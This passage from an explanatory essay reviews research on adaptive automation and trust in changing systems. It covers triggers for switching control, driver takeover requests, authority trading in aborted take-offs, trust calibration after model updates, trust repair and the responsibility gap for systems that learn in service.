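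A trigger based on measured performance is more specific to the individual. If a pilot starts to drift off her altitude, the system can take over the radio, the fuel checks or the flying itself. But her performance has to get worse before she gets any help. The threshold also matters. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which operators reported a higher workload with a performance trigger than with an event trigger or when they controlled the switching themselves. The performance trigger may have been so insensitive that it seldom activated.

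Other experiments have had better results. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) cites one from 2009 in which how well people noticed changes determined when a computer helped them recognise targets. These participants had a lower workload and understood the situation better than people who got no help or constant help.

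Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be measured continuously. This is useful because a supervisor may watch a screen for an hour without pressing any buttons, which leaves a performance trigger with nothing to measure. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* mentions experiments in which air traffic controllers did better when their brain signals determined how much assistance they got. However, the sensors can be expensive and can react to small, meaningless fluctuations, and some people do not want an employer to monitor their brain.

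A system can also use a model of the operator to predict trouble. One well-known model treats attention as several separate resources. It predicts that a pilot can listen to a controller while steering, because one task is verbal and the other spatial, but will struggle to follow two conversations at once. Another type of model compares the pilot's actions with scripts for known plans and flags a possible error if they match none. With a good model, the system can act before performance falls. Kaber and Riley combined modelling and measurement in 1999 by using worsening performance on a secondary task as an early sign that the operator would soon need help with the main one.

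Most of these triggers are entirely fixed, but Zhou and Liao also tested ways for a system that reads brain signals to keep learning as it meets new kinds of hazard. This is difficult because a neural network that trains on new situations tends to forget the old ones. Continued learning would also make the operator's job harder, because the threshold might move after the operator had learned when the system would step in.

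### Ten minutes of manual control

Adaptive automation usually takes work from a busy person, but it can also give work back to a person who has too little. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while automation handled the engine readings. They also had to notice when the automation failed, but they did this poorly for the first 40 minutes.

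Midway through the second session, everyone in one group had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures had to do so. A comparison group kept the automation throughout. After the ten minutes, the first two groups detected significantly more automation failures than before.

This result is encouraging because the remedy is simple and addresses the problem of inattentive monitoring that Bainbridge described. But the remedy may not have to be adaptive. Everyone in the first group got the task back at the same moment, whatever they were doing, so a timer could have achieved the same thing. Measuring performance would mainly spare people who were already monitoring well from having to take the task back. The experiment also lasted only an hour and a half, so it could not show how often an operator on a long shift would need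 the manual period, or whether it would still work after many repetitions.

### Leaving the choice to the operator

Gloria Calhoun, who studies drone control for the US Air Force, has argued that the operator should make the switch. Operators may know things that no sensor measures, such as when the hard part of a mission is nearly over. A change they make themselves is also unlikely to surprise them. Melman and colleagues note earlier findings that operators who do the switching feel more confident and more in control.

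Calhoun and her colleagues built an interface with four control modes for pilots who each supervise several drones. The modes ranged from manual flying to "plays", in which the pilot calls for a whole manoeuvre and the automation carries it out. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, the results were promising, and the pilots wanted still more freedom, including the ability to mix modes within one task.

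Rouse replied to this sort of argument that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. Operators have the least time to ask for help when they most need it. Some early experiments support him. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found in 1993 that tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to. A year later, Harris and others found that letting people decide when to switch could be less useful when the workload changed suddenly. People also tend to be overconfident about their performance and to misjudge their workload. But in another early experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide for themselves whether to automate a tracking task.

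Choice does not always help, even when there is no emergency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people controlling uninhabited vehicles choose how much the automation explained its advice. They found that more explanation helped people use the advice more accurately, but that being able to choose the amount made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

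Melman and colleagues compared the two arrangements using the steering of a simulated car. In its slow setting, the driver turned the steering wheel 25 degrees to turn the front wheels one degree, and the fast setting needed half as much. The slow setting is steadier on a straight road, and the fast one takes less effort on bends. Twenty-four drivers covered the same 14.3-kilometre route at a fixed 100 km/h under four conditions. Two conditions kept a single setting throughout. In the third, the car changed the setting at places the researchers had chosen, and in the fourth, the driver changed it with a button. Drivers in the fourth condition also saw a dashboard arrow showing when the car would have switched, which they could ignore.

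Drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort on bends when the car made the change in control, but a substantial share ranked the automatic version low.

Melman and colleagues think real cars could switch like this, since some speed-assistance systems already respond to the car's location. But the researchers chose the switching points, and the arrow showed these points to the drivers with the button. The experiment therefore tests whether people do better when they don't have to make the switch, not whether a machine judges the right moment better than a person does. Even having to press a button seems to have been a disadvantage. The drivers also did all the steering in every condition, so the result may not apply to a switch that hands over the whole task.

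In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 studies, mostly of cars and aircraft. Overall performance tended to be better when the system did the switching, while trust and situation awareness tended to be higher when the operator did. The workload results conflict. In a 2013 experiment by Sauer and others, operators reported lower workload when they had control. In 2018, Park and others, who also took objective measurements, found that workload was lower when the system had control. Saghafian and colleagues also report that operators are cautious with adaptable automation and change its level as little as possible, so they never learn much about what it can do.

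Sauer suggested a compromise in which the system notifies the operator that more help is available and lets her decide. The arrow in the steering experiment worked much like this, but drivers did worse on bends than when the car switched by itself. A prompt may help more when the operator has time to consider it.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, were more positive about letting the system switch control. They found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise and recover from failures, although there was less research on this. They add that these systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. A good crew member, for example, does not interrupt a pilot during a radio call to give her another job.

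### A car that watches the driver's eyes

In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested what a car should do when its driver looks away. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h. Six times during each drive, a beep signalled them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. The researchers had instructed them to look at the player while changing the CD. An eye tracker recorded whether they were looking at the road.

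In the "backup" condition, drivers steered by hand, and the car took over if they looked away for 1.5 seconds. It returned the steering after they had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the "forced" condition, the car steered while drivers watched the road and handed over the steering when they looked away. In the third condition, drivers steered by hand throughout.

| Typical (median) result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
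|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the middle of the lane | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, counting only manual steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the middle of the lane | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Number of drivers who liked it best | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition looks best in the first row only because the car steered 76% of the time. At the worst moment, a typical driver in the forced condition was more than 2.5 metres from the middle of the five-metre lane, and so had crossed its edge. The difference between the forced and manual conditions on this worst-moment measure was not statistically significant, but the backup condition was clearly better than both.

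When a driver stops supervising, some cars already on the road warn them and then withdraw assistance, partly to discourage them from relying on it too much. The experiment's forced condition, which similarly handed control to people who weren't looking, did not make them more attentive. They looked away slightly more than when they had no automation at all.

Drivers looked away most in the backup condition, when they knew the car would cover for them. This did no harm in the study because the simulated automation never failed and there was no other traffic. A driver who learned the same habit in a real car would be depending on a system that sometimes loses the lane. Backup automation is therefore safest if it can handle all of the driving while the driver is distracted, or if the driver can't rely on it in order to keep looking away.

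### When the machine should not ask

Under Billings's principle that pilots must be in command, the machine may propose a change of control but needs the pilot's approval. This limits the machine to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Inagaki thinks the principle is reasonable but not always right, and he used a mathematical model of an aborted take-off to show why.

An aircraft accelerating down the runway has a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and come back to land. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, so the pilot may hesitate.

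Inagaki compared the losses to expect when the pilot decides and when the computer does. A much simpler version gives the idea. Suppose that the computer aborts the take-off whenever it gets an alert, and that a pilot always decides correctly unless she hesitates, in which case she aborts too late. Then

expected loss with the computer = chance of a false alert × cost of a needless abort

expected loss with the pilot = chance of hesitating × cost of a late abort

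The numbers below are made up. Both chances are 10%, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless abort | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a late abort | 0.5 | 20 |
| Expected loss with the computer | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Expected loss with the pilot | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

The pilot should decide at low speed, when a moment's hesitation does little harm, but the computer should decide close to V1, when hesitation could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Inagaki's fuller model led to the same pattern, with a range of speeds in between where the better choice depends on the circumstances. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority.

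The argument depends on its estimates. In the made-up example, the pilot would be the better choice even just below V1 if more than 40% of alerts were false, or if she hesitated less than 2.5% of the time. An airline that could train its pilots not to hesitate would have little reason to give the decision to the computer. Inagaki also considered helping the pilot with a better display. Cockpits show "engine failure", which the pilot must interpret as "abort" before V1 and "go" after it. A display could show "go" or "abort" instead. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than trading authority between pilot and computer did.

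Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft applies a similar idea. The computer first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. This case is easier than the take-off because the pilot gets the first chance to act, almost nobody wants to fly into the ground, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does much less harm than a crash. Aborting a take-off at high speed is itself dangerous, so a false alert there matters more.

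Airliners have been more conservative. Their collision avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they can ignore the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The ground proximity warning does not fly the aircraft either. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to this warning immediately but still hit a mountain, because the speed brakes they had used for the descent were still extended. Inagaki suggests that the automation could have retracted the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust, as it is hard to imagine wanting both at once. This is probably the least controversial way for a machine to act without permission, since it would be helping with what the pilots had just decided to do.

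Even when speed matters, the best level of authority depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency in a nuclear plant caused by a ruptured steam generator tube. The operators finished soonest, on average, when the automation announced what it would do and gave them a limited time to veto it. Their workload was lowest when it acted and then told them.

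### Asking the driver to take over

A conditionally automated car, level 3 on the SAE scale, drives itself under certain conditions and lets the driver look away from the road. The car determines when control passes back to the driver. When it reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message, and the driver has to take the controls.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a 2019 review by Zhang and others of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation. Drivers took around three seconds on average. They took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes, and less time if the situation was more urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

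The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor guide to how much notice a car should give, because that time depends on urgency. If an experiment puts an obstacle a few seconds ahead, people react within a few seconds because they have to. They tend to take longer when there is no emergency, as in a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, where drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. A car also has to give enough notice for its slowest likely driver, and about half of drivers will be slower than the typical one.

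Most of these times end when the driver first touches the wheel or a pedal, which shows that the driver has responded but not that they understand the traffic. At 120 km/h a car travels 100 metres in three seconds. A driver who looks up from an email may have both hands on the wheel within that time without having noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. If the car treats the first touch as accepting control, the driver becomes responsible for steering before they can do it safely, which also affects who is liable if they crash.

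This problem was extreme for drivers in the forced condition. They saw a yellow light for three-quarters of a second and were then given control of the steering while still holding a CD. The simulated wheel made things worse because it did not move while the car was steering itself. If the driver was holding it at a different angle from the one the car had been using, the front wheels jumped to the new angle at handover.

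More notice would help, but a car can give it only for limits it can predict. Its map shows where the motorway ends, so it can warn the driver perhaps a minute ahead. For events it cannot predict, such as a lorry dropping its load, a level 3 car has to brake or steer for itself, at least until the driver is ready.

### Switching too often, or sharing the controls

Every change of control gives the operator one more thing to keep track of, and mode errors are more likely when the automation can change its own mode. Frequent changes are also disruptive. In a 1995 experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and people's performance suffered when the cycle was too short. A sensitive trigger can cause frequent switching by accident, as small fluctuations push a measurement back and forth across its threshold.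 One remedy is to make switching back harder than switching over. The car in the backup condition took control after 1.5 seconds but waited for 4.5 seconds of attention before returning it.

A driver can also be confused about what the automation is responding to. Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control is following car A when car C cuts in between them. If the driver thinks the system has detected C, she may not brake, even though the system may still be following A. A light that shows "cruise control on" doesn't help, because the controls and the mode haven't changed. Inagaki recommends that designers list every combination of the car the system is following and the car the driver thinks it is following, then work out how each could lead to a crash. The display needs to show which car the system has detected. This will not prevent every collision, because C might cut in too close for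 the system to brake in time.

Shared control avoids some of this confusion because the person and the machine do the same task at the same time, so there is no handover. In the version de Winter and colleagues discuss, motors in the steering wheel push gently towards the path the car has calculated. The driver feels the push and can follow it or steer against it. Because she never lets go of the wheel, she doesn't have to resume steering when the automation makes a mistake.

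The three researchers disagreed about whether sharing control is better than trading it. One argued that sharing cures the usual problems of automation, such as loss of skill and awareness. Another replied that trading is the more promising way to make roads safer. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, trades control, and it is useful because it does not wait for the driver. They eventually agreed that trading works better in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones. This makes sense, because on an empty motorway the automation can manage alone, and a driver who has to keep steering gains little from it. On a busier road it will make more mistakes, and the driver will catch them sooner with her hands on the wheel. But the conclusion comes mostly from argument, as very few experiments had compared the two.

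Sharing control also requires the person and the machine to work toward roughly the same goal. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to continue the landing but did not cancel the mode correctly. When he pushed the nose down, the autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and corrected for it, so he pushed harder. The aircraft crashed. A steering wheel that shares control needs motors weak enough for the driver to overpower easily. Otherwise, they could resist her in the same way when she swerves around a fallen branch.

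## How can people trust a system whose abilities change?

A pilot cannot check every part of a proposed route, so how closely she looks depends partly on how much she trusts the system that proposed it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) draws on research about trust between people to explain when people rely on machines. It argues that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, rather than as much trust as possible.

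Too much trust can lead to misuse of automation, and too little to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automation too little, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of the benefit.

Trust can match a system's ability on average and still mislead, so Lee and See also consider its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of ability. If someone trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. A pilot with highly specific trust relies on the altitude hold in clear air but watches it carefully in icing.

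Trust can rest on three kinds of information: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A pilot may trust an altitude-hold autopilot because it has kept her level on hundreds of flights, she understands how it corrects the aircraft's height, and she knows its designers meant it for steady flight. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile.

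Learning in service makes an autopilot's record and the pilot's knowledge of how it works weaker grounds for trust. If the autopilot readjusts its constants after every flight, its record partly comes from earlier versions, and the pilot's knowledge may go out of date. Its purpose is more likely to stay the same. Lee and See cite evidence that trust based on motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone, but that evidence comes from relationships between people. A pilot who is sure the engineers meant well may still not know whether their latest change worked.

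### How trust moves after a success or a failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every use of an automated aid instead of once at the end. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they tried to tell a picture they had seen from one they had not. In each trial, they chose a picture, received the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then marked their trust on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

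| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct one raised it. This can be reasonable, for example when a person is unsure whether the aid is right 90% of the time or is only guessing and right 50% of the time. The good aid is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as the guesser to make a correct recommendation, while the guesser is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 times as likely to make a wrong one. It therefore takes nearly three correct recommendations to offset one wrong one, which is close to the observed ratio.

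When the aid contradicted a correct first answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person followed the advice and got the answer wrong, but by only 3.7 if the person ignored it. This result is harder to justify, because the aid had made the same mistake both times. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. People who ignored the advice may also have trusted the aid less already, and so had less trust to lose.

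Even so, trust followed reliability fairly well over the whole experiment. Trust finished at about 57, 74 and 82 points in the three groups, ordered from the least reliable aid to the most reliable. But the participants got feedback after every trial, and in much real work people get none.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful language model persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. Their reliance fell to a level not significantly above chance (21%) only when they were very confident and also received feedback that the model was unhelpful. Reliance was high from the first trial, so it mostly did not come from good experiences with the model.

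Feedback can also change people's stated beliefs about an AI without changing how they rely on it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes this case from those in which stated beliefs do not change or change too little. A trust questionnaire alone would not show that people's reliance had stayed the same.

### A more accurate system that lets more errors through

Suppose an operator handles 100 tasks a week with an AI system, 80 routine and 20 hard. The system gets all the routine tasks right and ten of the hard ones wrong. By the time the developer installs an update, the operator has learned this pattern and catches all ten errors by checking every hard task and none of the routine ones.

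| | Old system | Updated system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 80 routine tasks, which she does not check | 0 | 2 |
| Errors on 20 hard tasks, which she checks | 10 | 4 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 2 |

The updated system makes fewer errors, but two of them are now in tasks that nobody checks. The operator's trust was well calibrated before the update and became miscalibrated after it, though she did nothing differently.

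She probably would not find out quickly. If she spot-checked ten routine tasks at random, she would have about a 24% chance of picking at least one of the two errors. She could check all 100 tasks, but that would be five times as much work. If the developer announced that accuracy had risen to 94%, she might decide to check less.

The example assumes that her checks are perfect. If she missed more than a third of the errors in the hard tasks, the update would help. For instance, if she missed half, five errors would have got through before the update and four afterwards (two in hard tasks and two in routine ones). Such an update does the most harm to people who had learned to work well with the old version.

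### Experiments with updates

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem with an online game. Workers labelled objects as defective or not with the help of an AI named Marvin. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the job unaided. But workers could learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also choose a "compute" option that was always right but earned nothing.

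Marvin was right 80% of the time until an update halfway through the 150 rounds raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These teams did better than before. For another group, the update introduced errors in new places, and teams did worse than those that kept the old, less accurate version because the workers had to relearn when Marvin would fail.

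The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over 75 objects, the update could therefore add at most 15 cents, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single new error. With a smaller penalty for mistakes, the same update might have helped. Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty to imitate work such as medicine, where the harm from a wrong decision can far exceed the benefit of a right one.

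They also proposed a way to measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = tasks both versions get right ÷ tasks the old version got right

In the operator's case, the old system got 90 tasks right. If the new system's four hard errors are all on tasks the old one also got wrong, compatibility is 88 ÷ 90, or about 98%, but she does not check either of the two tasks that the new system gets wrong and the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update locally compatible if it stays right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. The operator's update fails this test, but a developer would have to know which tasks she checks to find that out.

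Ordinary training does little to protect compatibility, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 40% to 76%. Few real updates use 25 times as much data as the previous version, so typical updates may be less disruptive.

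Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

A larger λ increases the penalty for errors on cases the model used to get right. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

### Showing people what the system can do now

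If an update has to introduce some new errors, the developer can help people find them, for example by displaying the system's confidence in each answer. The operator can then check any answer with low confidence, whether the task is routine or hard. But she has to know how accurate the system is at each confidence level. *Learning to Trust* (2026) used a model of people's choices to estimate that they at first treated an AI's reported confidence of 50% as about 65% accuracy. Their calibration improved with experience, but some people had still not learned by the 50th trial. If an update changed how confidence related to accuracy, everyone would have to learn the relationship again.

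Developers could show people the old and new versions side by side. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed results from 280 people who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software offered an updated agent. Participants in most groups could accept or reject it after a demonstration, and the researchers warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

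One group saw both versions of the agent on the board where they had just made their corrections. When the update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, they chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group saw both versions on a board chosen to maximize the difference in score, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users whether an explanation helped would not have revealed the problem.

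The familiar board probably misled people because a correction can fix the case in front of them while making the agent worse on others. In a comparison group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved it across all the test boards.

The software had to score both versions to find the most revealing board, and a developer who can do that already knows which one is better. A hospital or a cockpit may have no such score. A simpler approach would be to run both versions and look for disagreements. If the operator's tasks have yes-or-no answers, the two versions disagree on only two of the 80 routine tasks, the ones the update broke. She already checks the hard tasks, so checking those two as well would catch every error. This would be much harder with a system that makes plans, because two good plans can differ at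 every step.

### Designing the system to respond

In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) question whether calibration should be the goal. Lee also co-wrote the 2004 theory. They argue that research on calibration has neglected how people and capable machines influence each other. They want designers to support "a process of trusting", in which the automation responds to people and helps resolve conflicts between goals. For example, if a pilot rejected a proposed route because a passenger was ill, a responsive planner would find a quicker one and show the trade-offs.

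Basing trust on responsiveness suits machines that change, because nobody can keep a complete and current picture of what such a machine can do. But a responsive machine can still be wrong. A planner might offer a new route whenever the pilot objects, yet still be unsafe because the routes it offers are unsafe.

A narrower approach is for the system to estimate a person's trust and adjust to it. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had people search simulated buildings on a robot's advice. A search took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds, so light armour saved time on average only if the chance of gunmen was below 20%. The model estimated trust from whether people followed the advice and workload from how quickly they answered. The system then varied how much information it displayed,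 because more information can increase trust but takes longer to read. Akash and colleagues concluded that adjusting the display could improve the team's performance.

Such a system needs a good estimate of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests several, including this one:

new estimate = r × (+1 or −1) × AI's confidence + (1 − r) × old estimate

The sign is positive if the AI was right and negative if it was wrong. The value of r determines how quickly old results lose influence. With r at 0.3 and confidence at 90%, a success raises the estimate from 0 to 0.27, and a failure then lowers it to about −0.08. The formula gives successes and failures equal weight, although Yang and colleagues found that failures had a much larger effect. The researchers also trained a statistical model on users' reported trust, and that model could in principle learn this difference.

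### Repairing trust after errors

Designers could also build systems that can win back trust after a mistake, as de Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) propose in *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*. They argue that people are moving from using computers as tools towards having relationships with autonomous systems that act on their behalf. A person who lets a colleague down might apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better, and a machine could display similar messages.

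It is unclear how well trust repair works. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a review by Esterwood and Robert that found no consistent effects in research on robots. The 2023 paper defines trust repair as something an autonomous system does to raise a person's trust after an act that lowered it. This definition does not require the system to have become more reliable.

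The main objection to trust repair is that it can restore trust the system has not earned. Suppose the operator finds one of the routine errors and starts checking all 80 routine tasks. Her lower trust now protects her. If the system displays a convincing apology and she goes back to her old habit, two errors a week get through again.

Repairing trust is easier to defend when trust has fallen too far. A pilot who switches off a reliable collision warning after one false alarm is less safe, and an accurate explanation might persuade her to switch it back on. To test whether a message helps people decide which system to rely on, experimenters could give the same message after errors by a reliable system and an unreliable one. If trust rose equally in both, the message would be persuasive but would not help with that decision. A specific statement that the operator could check, such as a list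 of the routine tasks the update affects, would be more useful than an apology.

### Evidence about behaviour that has not happened yet

An operator who trusts a changing system is partly trusting behaviour that nobody has seen. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) consider what evidence could support such trust in spacecraft. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a system's real competence given its level of authority and the possible consequences of its actions. A planner might therefore be trustworthy enough to suggest a route but not to fly it.

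People usually rely on testing to show that a system can be trusted. Engineers qualify a spacecraft design by checking that it works in the conditions they expect, including the extremes. They only need to do this once, however many copies they build, "as long as the design does not change". A system that learns in service does not meet that condition. Autonomous systems are difficult to test even before they change, because they have to work in a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances. Engineers also cannot fully reproduce space on Earth, and a mistake in orbit could cause a collision.

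Engineers could repeat the tests after each change, but this takes time. By the statistical rule used earlier for driverless taxis, the operator would need about 300 routine tasks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. At 80 tasks a week, that would take nearly four weeks. If the developer released an update every two weeks, she would never finish testing one version before the next arrived.

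A track record has the same problem if it belongs to an earlier version. A record of the updates themselves may be more useful, because the same team may use the same methods and tests each time. But such a record grows slowly. After 20 updates without a harmful one, the true rate of harmful updates could still be as high as about one in seven, at the same level of confidence, and even that assumes future updates resemble past ones.

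Bounds on behaviour can justify some trust before the system has done anything new. Engineers could add fixed software that blocks any route the planner proposes below a safe altitude. They could test this software thoroughly, and the tests would remain valid as long as the planner could not alter it. The pilot would then have good reason to believe that the planner would not fly her into a hill, but not that its routes were otherwise good. Bounds also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, which may not include other traffic.

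Developers could tighten the bounds after each update and relax them as evidence accumulated. A new version of the planner might only suggest routes at first, then fly them in clear weather, and later fly them in cloud. This would limit the damage from a bad update but delay the benefits of a good one. A system that changed every few weeks might never get past the first stage.

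## Who is morally responsible when a system acts in ways nobody foresaw?

A developer can test every update, limit what each new version may do and still release a machine that hurts someone in a way nobody expected. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some of these cases no person is morally responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system in a tall office building. The system learns from the traffic and keeps changing its own settings to shorten the waits. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that nobody could have predicted what the system would do after it had adapted to that building. His argument runs roughly like this:

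1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The people who make and use a machine that learns in service do not know or control what it will do once it has learned.
3. Those people are therefore not responsible for what it does.

If the manufacturer and operator of a machine are not responsible for actions they could not foresee, nobody is. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either face the gap or stop using such machines, and he considers stopping unrealistic.

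Ordinary machines do not have this problem because the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people do not expect candles to explode. The makers of the lift system cannot write a manual that predicts what it will do after a year in a particular building. The system also learns by trial and error, so they cannot remove all its errors without stopping the learning.

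### What a person has to know

The first premise goes back to Aristotle, who held that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) accept this premise but add that ignorance is no excuse for someone who did not take enough care to find out. They wrote for safety engineers, whose job is largely to find out what a system might do.

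On this view, responsibility depends more on whether somebody should have foreseen an event than on whether anyone did. The MD-88 crew did not foresee that their autopilot would lose its altitude capture, but a search like Rushby's can find such surprises. Porter and colleagues say that the people who analyse a fixed system have a duty to understand it if its behaviour is understandable in principle. That standard is demanding for an airliner's automation, but it means that somebody is usually responsible when a fixed system does something unforeseen.

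The lift case also looks different when it is clear how much detail a person has to know. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the lifts carry 100 people in an hour. They could make everyone wait 60 seconds. Or they could make 99 people wait 40 seconds and one person wait 30 minutes, for an average of

(99 × 40 + 1,800) ÷ 100 = 57.6 seconds

A system that learns to minimise the average wait would adopt the second pattern. An engineer can see this without knowing who will be stranded, on which floor or on what day. She could add a fixed rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes.

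Matthias argues that statistical knowledge of this sort does not help to settle who is responsible, because knowing how most lifts perform is no guarantee against a particular error. But people are often responsible for risks when they cannot predict the details. A drunk driver is responsible even though he does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. The first premise is therefore too strong if it requires knowledge of the particular event. If it requires only knowledge of the kind of harm and roughly how likely it is, the makers of learning machines will often have that knowledge.

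### How much control the makers lose

Porter and colleagues split the second premise into causal control, which is control over what a system can do, and epistemic control, which is an understanding of how it does it. Giving a car the ability to overtake is a matter of causal control, while understanding how the car will use that ability is a matter of epistemic control.

Engineers have a good deal of both kinds of control over a fixed system. They have less over a system that learns in service, because its copies come to behave differently from one another. After an accident, engineers may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the design or in the learning. They may not even be able to tell a learning error from a new solution to a problem.

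One of the York group's examples is a system that gives patients personal health advice based on what it learns about them. Its designers could stop it from recommending exercise above a certain level, which would prevent some injuries but might also block a better plan for an unusual patient. The designers therefore still have some control and can be responsible for where they set the limit, although they have to set it without knowing everything the system might learn.

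As designers lose influence over how a learning system behaves, its users gain some. If a car's cruise control learns from its owner to follow closely, and a friend who borrows the car hits the vehicle in front, the owner helped to cause the crash. Porter and colleagues suggest that engineers and users both have a duty to give a learning system good examples. This seems too much to ask of an owner who was never told that the car was learning from her.

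The premise also leaves out systems such as the replanning autopilot, which can surprise its engineers even though it doesn't learn. But the engineers can rerun its fixed software after an accident and discover, for instance, that nobody had included other traffic in the model. They can rerun a system that learns in service only if someone saved the version that was running at the time.

### Responsibility for the decision to release it

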